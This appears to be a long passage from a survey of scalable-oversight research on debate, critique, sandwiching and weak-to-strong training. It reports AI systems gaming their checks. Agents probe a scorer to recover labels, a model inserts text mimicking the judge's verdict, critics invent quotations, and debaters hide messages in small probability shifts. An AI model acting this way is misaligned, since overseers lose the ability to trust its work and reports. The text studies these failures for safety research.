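The number of human judgements this version needs grows with K², where K measures how sensitive the final answer is to small changes in those judgements. If the chance that the human judge says "yes" shifts by at most 0.1 percentage points on every question, the chance of the final answer being "yes" shifts by less than K times that amount. Even when K is 1, the published protocol's constants give roughly 20 million human judgements on the disputed step. A "constant number of judgements" can be large, although constants in proofs are often far larger than practice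 requires.

The 2023 protocols also assume that Alice can write out an argument that a person could check in full, given enough time, and that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately. As Zhang and colleagues point out, this kind of proof defines what is correct by human judgements. If people consistently misread a type of clause, their misreading counts as the right answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open what happens when the oracle is wrong about some questions.

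The requirement to write everything out is a serious limit. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later post on the same line of research, explains that the version of an argument people can judge may be too long for the AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short. The post therefore considers debates that explore only part of the long version, as in the prime-counting game. Such debates bring back a problem that Barnes and Christiano found in their experiments.

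### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano described debates between people in front of human judges. They fixed several problems with the rules, but found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They had no remedy for these obfuscated arguments.

Suppose Alice presents an argument with 100 steps, one of which is false. Bob has good independent evidence that her conclusion is wrong, so he knows there is a bad step, but all 100 look equally plausible to him. If he challenges one at random, he has a 1% chance of picking the false step, and Alice wins the other 99% of the time, even if she doesn't know where the error is. If every step rests on 100 smaller ones and he has to guess again, his chance falls to one in 10,000.

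For example, a quick test can show that the product of two very large primes isn't prime, but there is no known fast way for an ordinary computer to find its factors. Alice claims that such a number is prime, splits the possible factors into 100 ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong but can't identify a range that contains one.

If the judge distrusts any long argument whose steps the debaters can't check, an honest argument with 100 true steps will lose too, because the judge can't tell it from a misleading one. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) had already identified questions on which a misleading argument takes a long rebuttal. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) calls obfuscated arguments the "primary failure mode" for its claim that debate gives the same result as a full examination of the argument.

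### Putting probabilities on the steps

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into smaller ones, but Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the false one. He gives each smaller claim a probability of being true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with the claim she picked until they reach a question that a person can answer. If Alice named the right direction, she earns more the further off Bob's probability was.

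With the 100-step argument, Bob can give every step a 99% chance of being true. Alice can't locate the false step either, so she will almost certainly pick a true one, and she gains almost nothing because Bob's estimate for that step is off by only one percentage point. Bob now wins when neither side can find the flaw, whereas Alice won under the old rules.

The drawback is that some good arguments lose too. An honest Alice can count on winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts don't add up to a large doubt about the whole. If each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of having its answer changed, the argument is ρ-stable when the chance of its conclusion changing is at most ρε.

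Suppose two-thirds of the studies in a drug review favour the drug, and the review concludes that most do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn this conclusion, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that ρ is 4. In a chain of 100 steps that must all be true, one error at a random place gives each step only a 1% chance of being wrong but always invalidates the conclusion, so ρ is 100. The protocol saves effort over writing everything out only when ρ is much smaller than the number of claims in each split, so it suits a review of evidence better than a long deduction.

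Honest Alice's guaranteed reward also shrinks quickly as the debate gets deeper. With d levels of splitting, it is 1/ρ^(d+1), on a scale where the last round is worth at most 1. For five levels, that is about 1/4,000 if ρ is 4 and 1/1,000,000 if ρ is 10. Developers would have to detect this small signal during training.

Bob may need much more computation than Alice. The theorem's bound on his computation grows eightfold with each extra claim in a split, so it is practical only when Alice splits her argument into a few claims at a time. In the 100-step example, Bob only has to assign equal odds to the steps, but a cleverer obfuscation might force him to do more.

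The protocol is safe even when an argument is not stable, because an honest Bob can beat any false argument, but the judge will reject some true arguments that are unstable. The original theorem's definition of stability contained an error. Three researchers found and fixed it, and became co-authors of the July 2026 version.

### How little the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, counted how many bits of a debate the judge must read. One debater, Alice, writes down the result of every elementary operation in a computation, and the other, Bob, names one he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's choice, the result of that operation and its two inputs. For a computation with a million operations, Bob's choice takes 20 bits and the three values take one bit each, so the judge reads 23 bits. They also proved that, for every problem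 an efficient debate can decide, the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

This makes debate seem to require very little work from the judge, but the 2026 proof brings back the assumption, which the 2023 protocols had removed, that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computing power and questions about human values among the open problems.

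Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate needs two equally able AIs with the right incentives, one of them truthful. In one of their alternatives, a single AI proves its answer to the judge, who checks a few of the human judgements it depends on. This works if the answer would stay the same even if a small share of those judgements were wrong. If that share is 1%, the most efficient version needs on the order of 100 checks. The review of drug studies would qualify, but the 4,000-page contract wouldn't, because a single bad definition can make a guarantee worthless. An opponent who can point to the definition is still very useful for that kind of work.

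### Is the advantage computation or learning?

All these theorems describe an AI that surpasses the judge mainly in computation. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue that this picture is probably wrong. They start from the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that an ordinary or quantum computer can efficiently simulate any physical computing device. A superhuman AI is still such a device, so they think it is unlikely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems, let alone the harder problems in PSPACE. When an AI seems to solve a very hard problem, as AlphaFold did with protein structures, it has probably learned which cases occur in nature. They conclude that a theory of oversight should study learning.

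The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 is a test of this argument. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of n true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Trying every setting takes 2^n attempts, and the hypothesis was that every method needs, in the worst case, a number of steps that grows exponentially with n. The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026) that OpenAI's AI had refuted it. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation came with a proof checked in Lean and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), where o(n) stands for an exponent that grows more slowly than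 n. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input.

P versus NP remains open, as The New York Times also reported. An algorithm can run faster than exponential time and still be far too slow. For example, a hypothetical algorithm that takes 2^√n steps would need 2^100 steps for a problem with 10,000 variables, or about 40,000 years at a billion billion steps a second. So the conclusion of Lechner and colleagues could still be right.

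The Church–Turing thesis is not enough to show that no AI could quickly solve every case of an NP-hard problem. It limits machines to what efficient algorithms can do, but it doesn't establish which efficient algorithms exist. One must also assume that no fast algorithm for the problem exists. Most experts do assume this, but many results about which problems are hard had also assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and they have now lost that support.

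In another way, the refutation supports their view of where an AI's advantage lies. The AI systems discovered a better algorithm, and now that it is public, people can learn it too. Debate also handles this kind of advantage well. If Alice says that no setting satisfies the conditions and Bob can find one that does, he shows it to the judge, who can check each condition without understanding the algorithm. If the problem is too large even for Bob, Alice's false claim stands, much as in an obfuscated argument.

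Lechner and colleagues then study debaters who must learn from successive verdicts how the judge decides. In one constructed example, opposing debaters can give wrong answers in half of all rounds, while debaters who cooperate to learn from the judge make at most one mistake. But the cooperating debaters both want the right answer, which overseers can't assume, so this doesn't show that cooperation is safer.

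Their result about judging errors matters more in practice. Suppose the best learner would make d mistakes with a perfect judge, but the actual judge gives k wrong verdicts. For some problems, every learner then makes a number of mistakes proportional to k times d. With d = 10 and k = 100, that is on the order of 1,000 mistakes. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, 100 wrong labels lead to a little over 100 mistakes on a problem of similar difficulty. So developers can't assume that a model trained with a judge who is right 99% of the time will be right as often.

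### Correct verdicts and selective truth

Even when the judge reaches the correct verdict, the debaters can choose which true things the judge hears. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and the debater who says so wins. But that debater can pick evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance is the cause, a question nobody asked the judge to decide.

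They prove a version of this for the 2023 protocol with varying human judgements. In each round, the debater shifts a reported probability slightly up or down, depending on the hidden message. If the shifts are small enough, they hardly affect who wins and give an honest opponent no grounds to object, but the information they carry builds up over many rounds.

With the published constants and K = 1, the proof covers undetected shifts of up to about 0.04 percentage points. With shifts that small, the leak would take millions of rounds to become substantial. The proof measures only how much information the transcript contains, not whether a reader notices or believes it. A skilled advocate who chooses among true statements in plain language could probably steer a judge much faster.

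Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent challenge a pattern of small errors over a window of recent rounds. By their formula, a window of 256 rounds is enough to catch a persistent shift at the upper end of the previously undetected range. Smaller shifts need longer windows and therefore more work from the judge. The check is designed to detect biased numbers, so it wouldn't catch a debater who reports every probability accurately but chooses which facts to discuss.

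### The verdict under each definition

How well debate works depends on what the AI does better than people. The theorems cover any amount of extra computation, as long as the honest debater can find the flaw in the opponent's argument. Debate can handle extra knowledge if a debater can show the judge the relevant document or measurement, but as Irving and colleagues note, nobody can usefully debate whether a hidden coin landed heads. It can handle new concepts only if the judge can apply them by fixed rules. None of the theorems protects a judge from a debater with superior persuasive skill.

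Debate could meet the practical standard for a peak-human system. Good specialists can understand the statements and will usually decide the last small question correctly. The debaters are about as persuasive as the best human advocates, whom courts already deal with. Obfuscated arguments remain a weakness, since Barnes and Christiano found them in debates between people.

At the expert-ensemble level, debate has an advantage over assistants that each check one field. Bob gains from finding any flaw, so he has a reason to look for one in the contract's penalty clause, which involves both engineering and tax. If he finds one, he may be able to split the dispute into one question for an engineer and another for a tax lawyer. Debate could therefore meet the practical standard if the right specialists are available as judges, but the theorems don't show that cross-field disputes can always be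 split this way.

For a narrow-domain superhuman system, debate is sufficient in fields where disputes end in something people can check and the honest debater can find the flaw in its opponent's argument. Mathematics and Go often meet these conditions, but law often doesn't, particularly when a recommendation has no short justification. A system that drafts better than every lawyer may also argue better, so the person judging a legal debate would face its persuasive skill on the questions where help is most needed.

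Debate fails the ideal standard for a broadly beyond-human system, and nobody has shown that it meets the practical one. Supporters who apply the PSPACE theorem to such a system assume, usually without saying so, that it surpasses people only in computation. Such a system would also have knowledge and concepts that people lack, and could probably find the few questions a judge gets wrong. People could still rely on debates that end in a mechanical check, such as whether a particular number is prime, because persuasion can't change the result.

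## Experiments that stand in for superhuman systems

The debate theorems prove what follows if debaters and judges meet certain conditions. Experiments are needed to show how real debaters and judges behave, but researchers have no broadly superhuman system to test, so they put the overseer at a disadvantage instead. They recruit people who lack the relevant expertise, hide a text from the judge, use a weaker AI model as the judge, or train a strong model on a weaker model's answers. Because they know the right answers, they can count the overseer's mistakes.

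Each experimental design assumes a definition of "superhuman". If an experiment recruits non-experts, superhuman means better than a layperson, and if it hides a text from the judge, superhuman means having more information. A weaker judge represents a gap in general ability, and weak training labels represent a teacher who knows less than the student. A result applies to real oversight only if the future AI's advantage is the kind the experiment imitated.

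### Non-experts, with experts as the reference

In the essay on "narrowly superhuman" models, Cotra proposed a test now called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model, using any technique they like but no help from the experts. The experts check the results once the ordinary people are satisfied with them. In Cotra's example of health advice from GPT-3, the experts would be doctors. A technique that kept passing such tests would be a candidate for supervising work that no expert can check.

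Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in 2022, using answer keys instead of the experts. Participants answered multiple-choice questions, either from school and professional exams or about a 5,000-word story that they had only five minutes to consult. They could chat with an AI assistant that often made mistakes.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57% | 49% |
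| The model alone (best result) | 66% | 67% |
| One person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, voting by confidence | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People working with the model did better than the people or the model did alone. They asked it for quotations they could look up in the story and restarted the conversation to see whether it would repeat an answer. But they sometimes believed confident false claims. When the four people's combined vote on an exam question was at maximum confidence, it was right only 81% of the time.

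On each of two tasks, Bowman and colleagues excluded one of the five participants for scoring so high without help (84% and 89%). Both excluded participants, working alone, beat the combined vote of the other four, who used the model. Excluding them fits the design, since the model wasn't ahead of them, but it limits the result to overseers whom the model outperforms. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, so they could learn which techniques worked. People overseeing a superhuman system would rarely get such feedback.

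Sandwiching needs experts who know the answer, so it can't test oversight of AI beyond peak-human ability. Bowman and colleagues' result supports a claim about AI that is more capable than a layperson but less capable than a specialist, which falls short of all four definitions. To extend the method to a peak-human system, researchers could use good specialists as the "non-experts" and a coordinated team with plenty of time as the reference. This would stop working once the AI matched the team too, because no one could then serve as the expert.

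### Hiding a text from the judge

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of story questions in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two AI debaters read the story and argued for different answers. The judge, a person or another AI model, saw only the arguments and short quotations that a program had confirmed were in the story. One baseline was the judge's own guess without the story. Another was consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer the researchers assign it, right or wrong.

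Kenton and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2024 with other models and two more reading tasks. They reported that debate made judges more accurate than either baseline, except for the weakest judge they tested, which did no better than guessing. But every judge did best when it could read the text itself.

Hiding a text from the judge is therefore a mild handicap, because the judge could have answered the question with the text in hand. The result supports oversight of a peak-human system that has read more than its overseer has time for, where a flaw might be a conflict between two pages of the 4,000-page contract. It doesn't apply to a system that uses ideas the judge can't follow, and testing that case would require hidden material that the judge couldn't understand even with unlimited time.

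### Using a weaker model as the judge

Kenton and colleagues also ran six tasks in which nothing was hidden from the judges, covering mathematics, logic, science and questions about images. The debaters were Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were that model and three weaker ones.

Debate beat consultancy here too, but consultancy is an easy baseline. The consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who believes everything scores 50%. A judge who answers the question directly, without help, is a harder baseline, and debate gave no clear gain over it on the five text tasks. Among the weaker judges, GPT-3.5 did slightly better with debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference, and Gemma 7B, the weakest, did worse. Gemini 1.5 Pro also did worse when it judged debates between copies of itself.

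Results were more encouraging when the AI chose which side to argue. A single consultant convinced judges about as often when it had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. When an opponent argued against the choice, judges caught far more of the wrong answers but also rejected some right ones. This tradeoff is worthwhile in training, because approving a wrong answer teaches the system to repeat it.

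These debaters were chatbots following instructions, and nobody had trained them to win debates. Their developers had trained them to be honest, which may have made them poor liars. The judges hadn't practiced judging debates either. So the experiment couldn't show what happens when a debater has learned which arguments work on a particular judge.

### When a critic helps an AI judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) looks for the conditions under which debate helps when nothing is hidden. In its version of debate, one copy of the stronger model solves a problem and argues for its solution. Another copy, the critic, decides whether it agrees and explains why. The weaker judge reads both arguments and decides whether the solution is right. In the baseline, the first copy argues alone. The researchers don't assign either copy a position to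 defend, so the baseline is fairer than ordinary consultancy.

The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test, where the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. Software tests and hidden solutions provided the right verdicts.

Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1 instead of accuracy. F1 for the verdict "right" combines the share of the judge's "right" verdicts that were correct with the share of right solutions that the judge recognised. Macro-F1 averages this with the same figure for the verdict "wrong". If 80 of 100 solutions are right, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 80% but a macro-F1 of only 44%, because it never finds a wrong solution.

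| Task | Debater (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Change in macro-F1 with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
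| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

With simpler instructions to the judge, the first gain shrank to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the safer estimate.

The size of the gap between debater and judge doesn't explain which pairs gained from debate. Among the programming pairs, the one with the smallest gap (8.5 points) gained the most, and the one with the largest (13.2 points) gained nothing. Elasky and colleagues found two other differences. In the pairs that gained, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections against the problem. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often only summarised what it had been told. Among the correct verdicts that were reviewed, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking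 in 67–82% without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. There were only five pairs, and the three that gained are also the most capable, so general ability could be the underlying cause.

Most of the benefit came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. In the three pairs that gained, the approval rate for wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the rejection rate for correct solutions hardly changed. Replacing the critic with a second consultant didn't produce the same gain on the programming tasks, so the extra computation alone wasn't responsible.

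Further rounds of argument made almost no difference. In the pairs that gained, judges who saw only the critic's opening statement agreed with judges who saw the full debate on 94–99% of verdicts. The theorems depend on many exchanges, but the benefit here came from a single critique, so the result is closer to the studies of AI-written criticism than to a test of the theorems.

When the judges had a critic, their scores also ended up within three points of the critic's own. In effect, they learned to agree with a better-informed adviser, which is useful when the adviser is trying to be accurate, as these critics were. The result doesn't show how judges would do with a better-informed adviser that was trying to get the wrong verdict, which an overseer worried about deception needs to know.

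### When debate changes people's minds

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested human judges as well as AI ones, with 507 human judgements in all. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known developments in science and technology. One pair was about whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or merely funded early research. A judge picked a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words to defend its assigned statement.

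Carro and colleagues recruited roughly equal numbers of people who started with a correct and an incorrect general belief about the topic, so they could count how often debate corrected a mistake and how often it caused one. The AI judges in the table were not given a belief beforehand.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People without expertise | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
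| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma 3 4B were statistically significant. Consultancy made people more confident but didn't improve their accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The human result is modest evidence in favor of debate. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after. If all 92 had guessed at random, at least 53 would have been right about 9% of the time, so it isn't certain that these judges ended up better than chance. They also started below chance, at 41%. If the debates had only made people unsure and left them guessing, accuracy would still have risen to about 50%, which is more than half of the improvement. The consultancy group started near 50%,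 so guessing would have barely changed its accuracy.

Combining several people's judgements worked better. When Carro and colleagues pooled individual verdicts and weighted them by confidence, the share of correct group decisions rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other produced no gain beyond that from reading it.

Carro and colleagues also instructed AI judges to hold a general belief, true or false, and let them deliberate in panels. When the panel was three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the only judge with the correct belief abandoned a right answer 26% of the time, while the only judge with the false belief switched to the right answer 18% of the time. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern. Several copies of one overseer may therefore add little protection, and requiring them to agree can do harm. When the copies had to reach a consensus,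 deliberation lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%.

### Do the two studies conflict?

The two studies' results differ less than their titles suggest. One title reports that debate helps weak AI judges and the other that it doesn't, but Elasky and colleagues found no benefit in two of their five pairs, and Carro and colleagues found a significant benefit for GPT-5.2. In both studies, the effect of debate on an AI judge depended heavily on which model was judging.

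The studies also measure different things. Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic improves on one-sided advocacy, while Carro and colleagues tested whether a debate improves on the judge's first opinion. Judges in the first study could check a critic's counterexample by tracing it through the program. Judges in the second could not look up aviation policy, so they could only weigh one confident paragraph against another. The critic in the first study could also agree with a good solution, whereas one side of every debate in the second argued for a falsehood.

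The AI judges' starting points also matter. Most of the larger models already knew the facts and began at 85% or more, so they had more room to get worse than to improve. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and helps less at changing what they already believe. This would also explain why Khan and colleagues found gains for AI judges who could not see the text.

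The two studies would conflict only if the same judges gained from debate in one and lost from it in the other, on the same task and against the same baseline. Nobody has run that comparison, and the difference in results could come entirely from what each kind of judge knew beforehand. An informative experiment would give people the programming problems and give AI models debates about events after their training. If people did better than AI judges on both, that would suggest that AI judges are poor substitutes for people.

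The best format may also depend on the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a procedure in which two AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step and report what they agree on. With the weakest judges, the procedure did 6.3% better than debate on average. With two stronger groups of judges, it did 3.7% and 2.8% worse, perhaps because those judges could learn from the opposing arguments in a debate. A weak judge may find a consensus easier to check, but if both advisers make the same mistake, neither will point it out.

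These experiments all support claims about AI that is better than a particular judge at a particular task. They also provide some evidence about peak-human systems, if we assume that a specialist facing a slightly better AI is in a similar position to a layperson or a small model facing a larger model. To test this assumption, researchers would need specialists to judge questions at the edge of their field that someone can settle later.

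### Training on a weaker model's labels

In the designs above, the strong AI helps the overseer judge better. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* whether developers could instead train a good model on the overseer's poor judgements without first improving them. The hope is that a strong model already understands the task from its earlier training, so flawed labels are enough to show it which task people want done.

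The experiment has three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct answers and have it label new examples. Its accuracy is the weak performance.
2. Train a large model on those labels, mistakes included, and measure its accuracy.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

(student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor).

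If the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student it trained is right 70% of the time, and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 10 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, or 50%. A student that only copied its supervisor would recover 0%.

Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, used models from the GPT-4 family whose training computation differed by up to a factor of ten million. Students almost always beat their supervisors, by margins that varied with the task. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a GPT-2-level model labelled the examples. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% of the gap when the supervisor was nearly as large as they were, and almost none when it was very small.

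The results were worst for reward modeling, in which the models predicted which chatbot answers people would prefer. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This task is the closest to actual oversight, and Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably work poorly for superhuman models without improvements.

Two changes to the training helped on some tasks. One rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers even when they contradicted the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and largest student, this raised the share of the gap recovered on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. The other change was to train a series of models, each labelling examples for a slightly larger one. This helped in chess, but made little difference on language questions and none in reward modeling.

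Burns and colleagues gave two main reasons why the analogy with people and superhuman AI may fail, and both suggest that their results are too optimistic. The first is that a future model will probably be very good at predicting what people would say. If trained on human labels, it might reproduce human judgement, errors included, instead of using its own. The large models in the experiments had not been trained to imitate small ones, and the largest copied their supervisors' mistakes less often. The second reason is that the models' earlier training had already included human-level answers to many of the tasks, or something close to them. There may be no such examples of superhuman knowledge, which could make it harder to draw out. In a small test of the second concern, an image model whose earlier training included no labels still did considerably better than the weaker model that supervised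 it.

The measure requires a ceiling, and therefore correct answers, so nobody can calculate it for work that people can't check. The overseer also can't use it to decide which of the student's answers to trust. In the example, the student might correct 20 of the supervisor's answers in every 100 and get wrong 10 that the supervisor had right. The supervisor would then see 30 disagreements and couldn't tell which 10 were the student's mistakes.

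*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derived mathematical bounds on the student's errors. The bounds depend mainly on the quality of the weak supervisor, including how well its confidence matches its accuracy, and on stopping training before the student learns the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues had already seen students learn these mistakes. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell, and choosing the best time to stop required knowing the correct answers.

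In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic gave the problem to AI agents in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Two people first spent a week tuning four existing methods, using a model with half a billion parameters to supervise one with four billion. They recovered 23% of the gap on a set of chat preferences, a task similar to the one that had gone badly in 2023. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on it for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%.

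That is close to a complete solution, but only for one pair of small models on one set of data. One of the agents' better ideas had recovered 78% of the gap on the small models. When Wen, Qiu and colleagues used it to train a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, it improved the result by only half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect that they applied the idea badly and that a better way of asking the model for its own opinion might work. They also note that the agents tended to exploit peculiarities of the specific data and models.

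The agents cheated as well. They could submit answers for scoring unlimited times, and some worked out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. On programming tasks, some ran the code to see whether it worked and ignored the weak supervisor. The researchers hadn't predicted these tricks, and found them because the agents' work was still easy to understand. They also confirmed the leading idea on mathematics and programming data that the agents hadn't used to develop it. So a study of how to supervise stronger AI relied on people who could still check the AI's work.

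Researchers wrote or checked most of the correct answers in these experiments, so the results support claims only up to about peak-human ability, even though Burns and colleagues were aiming at models far beyond it. They propose a useful extension in which schoolchildren label examples for the strongest available models, which would replace the small model's mistakes with human ones. A harder test would use a skill that the model learned through trial and error and that no human text describes.

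### Training debaters against a weaker judge

Most debate experiments used models without further training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a weaker judge's verdicts, which puts the judge under the optimization pressure it would face in practice. RLAIF is reinforcement learning with ratings from an AI model, and reward hacking is learning to exploit errors in those ratings instead of doing the task well.

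The model solved competition mathematics problems, and a smaller model, which didn't change during training, judged whether each final answer was right. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate version, the model that wrote the solutions also learned to write critiques of them, and its reward for a critique was higher when the judge rated the solution less likely to be correct.

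Without a critic, the ratings kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The model learned to insert comments written to look like the judge's own verdict, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. With a critic, this behaviour didn't appear, and accuracy stayed near its peak. That stability matters more than the peak accuracy, because developers who lack the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

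The highest accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it (the baseline), compared with 77.3% for a model trained on correct answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues describe this as recovering 45% of the gap, but they measure the gap from the baseline's best score, while Burns and colleagues measure it from the weak supervisor's score. The weak supervisor here is the judge, which solved 66.7% of the problems by itself. Measured from that score, debate recovered about 76% of the gap and the baseline 56%. Such percentages aren't directly comparable across papers unless the gaps are measured from the same starting point.

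Debate also created a new way to fool the judge. In early runs, critiques kept getting longer, and the critic won almost every time because length impressed the judge. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this but sometimes left too little room to explain a subtle error. With an even weaker judge, the critic invented quotations and errors, and the judge often believed it. Letting the other side reply improved the verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think that fooling the judge is the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players. The theorems rule this out by assuming that the judge gets the last small question right.

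They also doubt how well their judge stands in for a person. The two models have similar designs and training, so people judging a superhuman system might fail in quite different ways. They add that the comparison would be apt if developers used each generation of AI to judge the next. The experiment would then be a small-scale test of one step in that process, and extending it would mean repeating the step several times while people check whether errors build up. The result therefore supports oversight of a system slightly more capable than a trusted AI overseer, in a field where answers are clearly right or wrong.

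### The verdict under each definition

The experiments give limited support for using these methods to oversee a peak-human system. A critic can help a weaker judge who checks what the critic points out, and people can learn from a debate about a subject they don't know. Critique and debate could therefore both meet the practical standard when a specialist can follow the objections. Training on weak labels is harder to rely on alone, but specialists could check a sample of the cases where the student disagrees with the labels to see which was right.

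There is no direct evidence at the expert-ensemble level. The groups in these studies were laypeople or AI models voting on the same question, whereas a team of specialists has to combine different knowledge. Researchers could test this level by planting flaws in projects that span several fields and checking whether specialists with AI debaters or critics find them. The flaws would have to be ones that appear only when two fields are considered together.

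Some AI systems are already superhuman in narrow domains, and researchers don't need a stand-in for them in fields where answers can be checked mechanically. For example, mathematicians could judge AI-written arguments, some of them faulty, with help from debaters. Researchers could then score the verdicts using a proof checker that the judges can't see. This would measure how well oversight works when a system is more capable than any human expert. The result would apply to mathematics but would be weak evidence about law.

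None of these designs shows that oversight of a broadly beyond-human system meets either standard. Weak-to-strong generalization addresses such systems most directly, since it doesn't require people to understand the work. But its successes come from tasks with known answers, and its results are weakest on the kind of judgement that oversight needs. If a student model trained this way disagreed with every human expert, the experts would have no known answer to check whether it had surpassed them or was mistaken.

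## Superhuman ability as a distance: measuring the gap and overseeing across it

Each of the four definitions sets a threshold that an AI system either passes or doesn't. But most of the experiments on debate and critique used a system only somewhat ahead of its judge, so they don't show how oversight changes as the lead grows. Some researchers therefore treat superhuman ability as a distance between the system and its overseer. They ask how quickly oversight gets worse as the distance grows, and whether people could oversee a much stronger system through a chain of AIs, each overseeing a slightly stronger one. Answering either question requires a unit of distance, and the available units work poorly above the level of the best people.

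### Oversight as a matter of cost

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Shlegeris (2024) describes an AI system that takes more actions than people have time to investigate, although they could understand any one of them if they investigated it for long enough. He considers this case more central to scalable oversight than the one people often describe, in which actions are too subtle for anyone to understand. In Shlegeris's case, a good oversight method gives people better judgements for the same amount of human time, or equally good judgements for less.

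Suppose a project has 100,000 hours of expert time and its AI submits 50,000 changes to a program, so reviewers can spend two hours on each. They will probably miss a security hole that takes 100 hours to find, even though they have the skill to find it. If an AI assistant cuts the search to one hour, the same reviewers will catch it.

On this view, the distance between system and overseer is the time the overseer needs to reach a reliable judgement.

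If an action is so subtle that judging it would use up the whole project's budget, it makes no difference whether people could have understood it with unlimited time. But Shlegeris thinks much of the risk comes from early transformative systems that aren't much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that a dangerous action by such a system would get past a review that used the whole project's budget, but very plausible that it would get past the review it would actually receive.

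If larger models can learn from fewer examples, Shlegeris suggests, developers may do best to train them on far fewer and far more expensive judgements than they use today. The same 100,000 hours would cover 1,000 reviews of 100 hours each, long enough to find the security hole in any change reviewed this way. Delay can matter as much as cost, because an AI that needs approval for a risky action sits idle until the review is finished.

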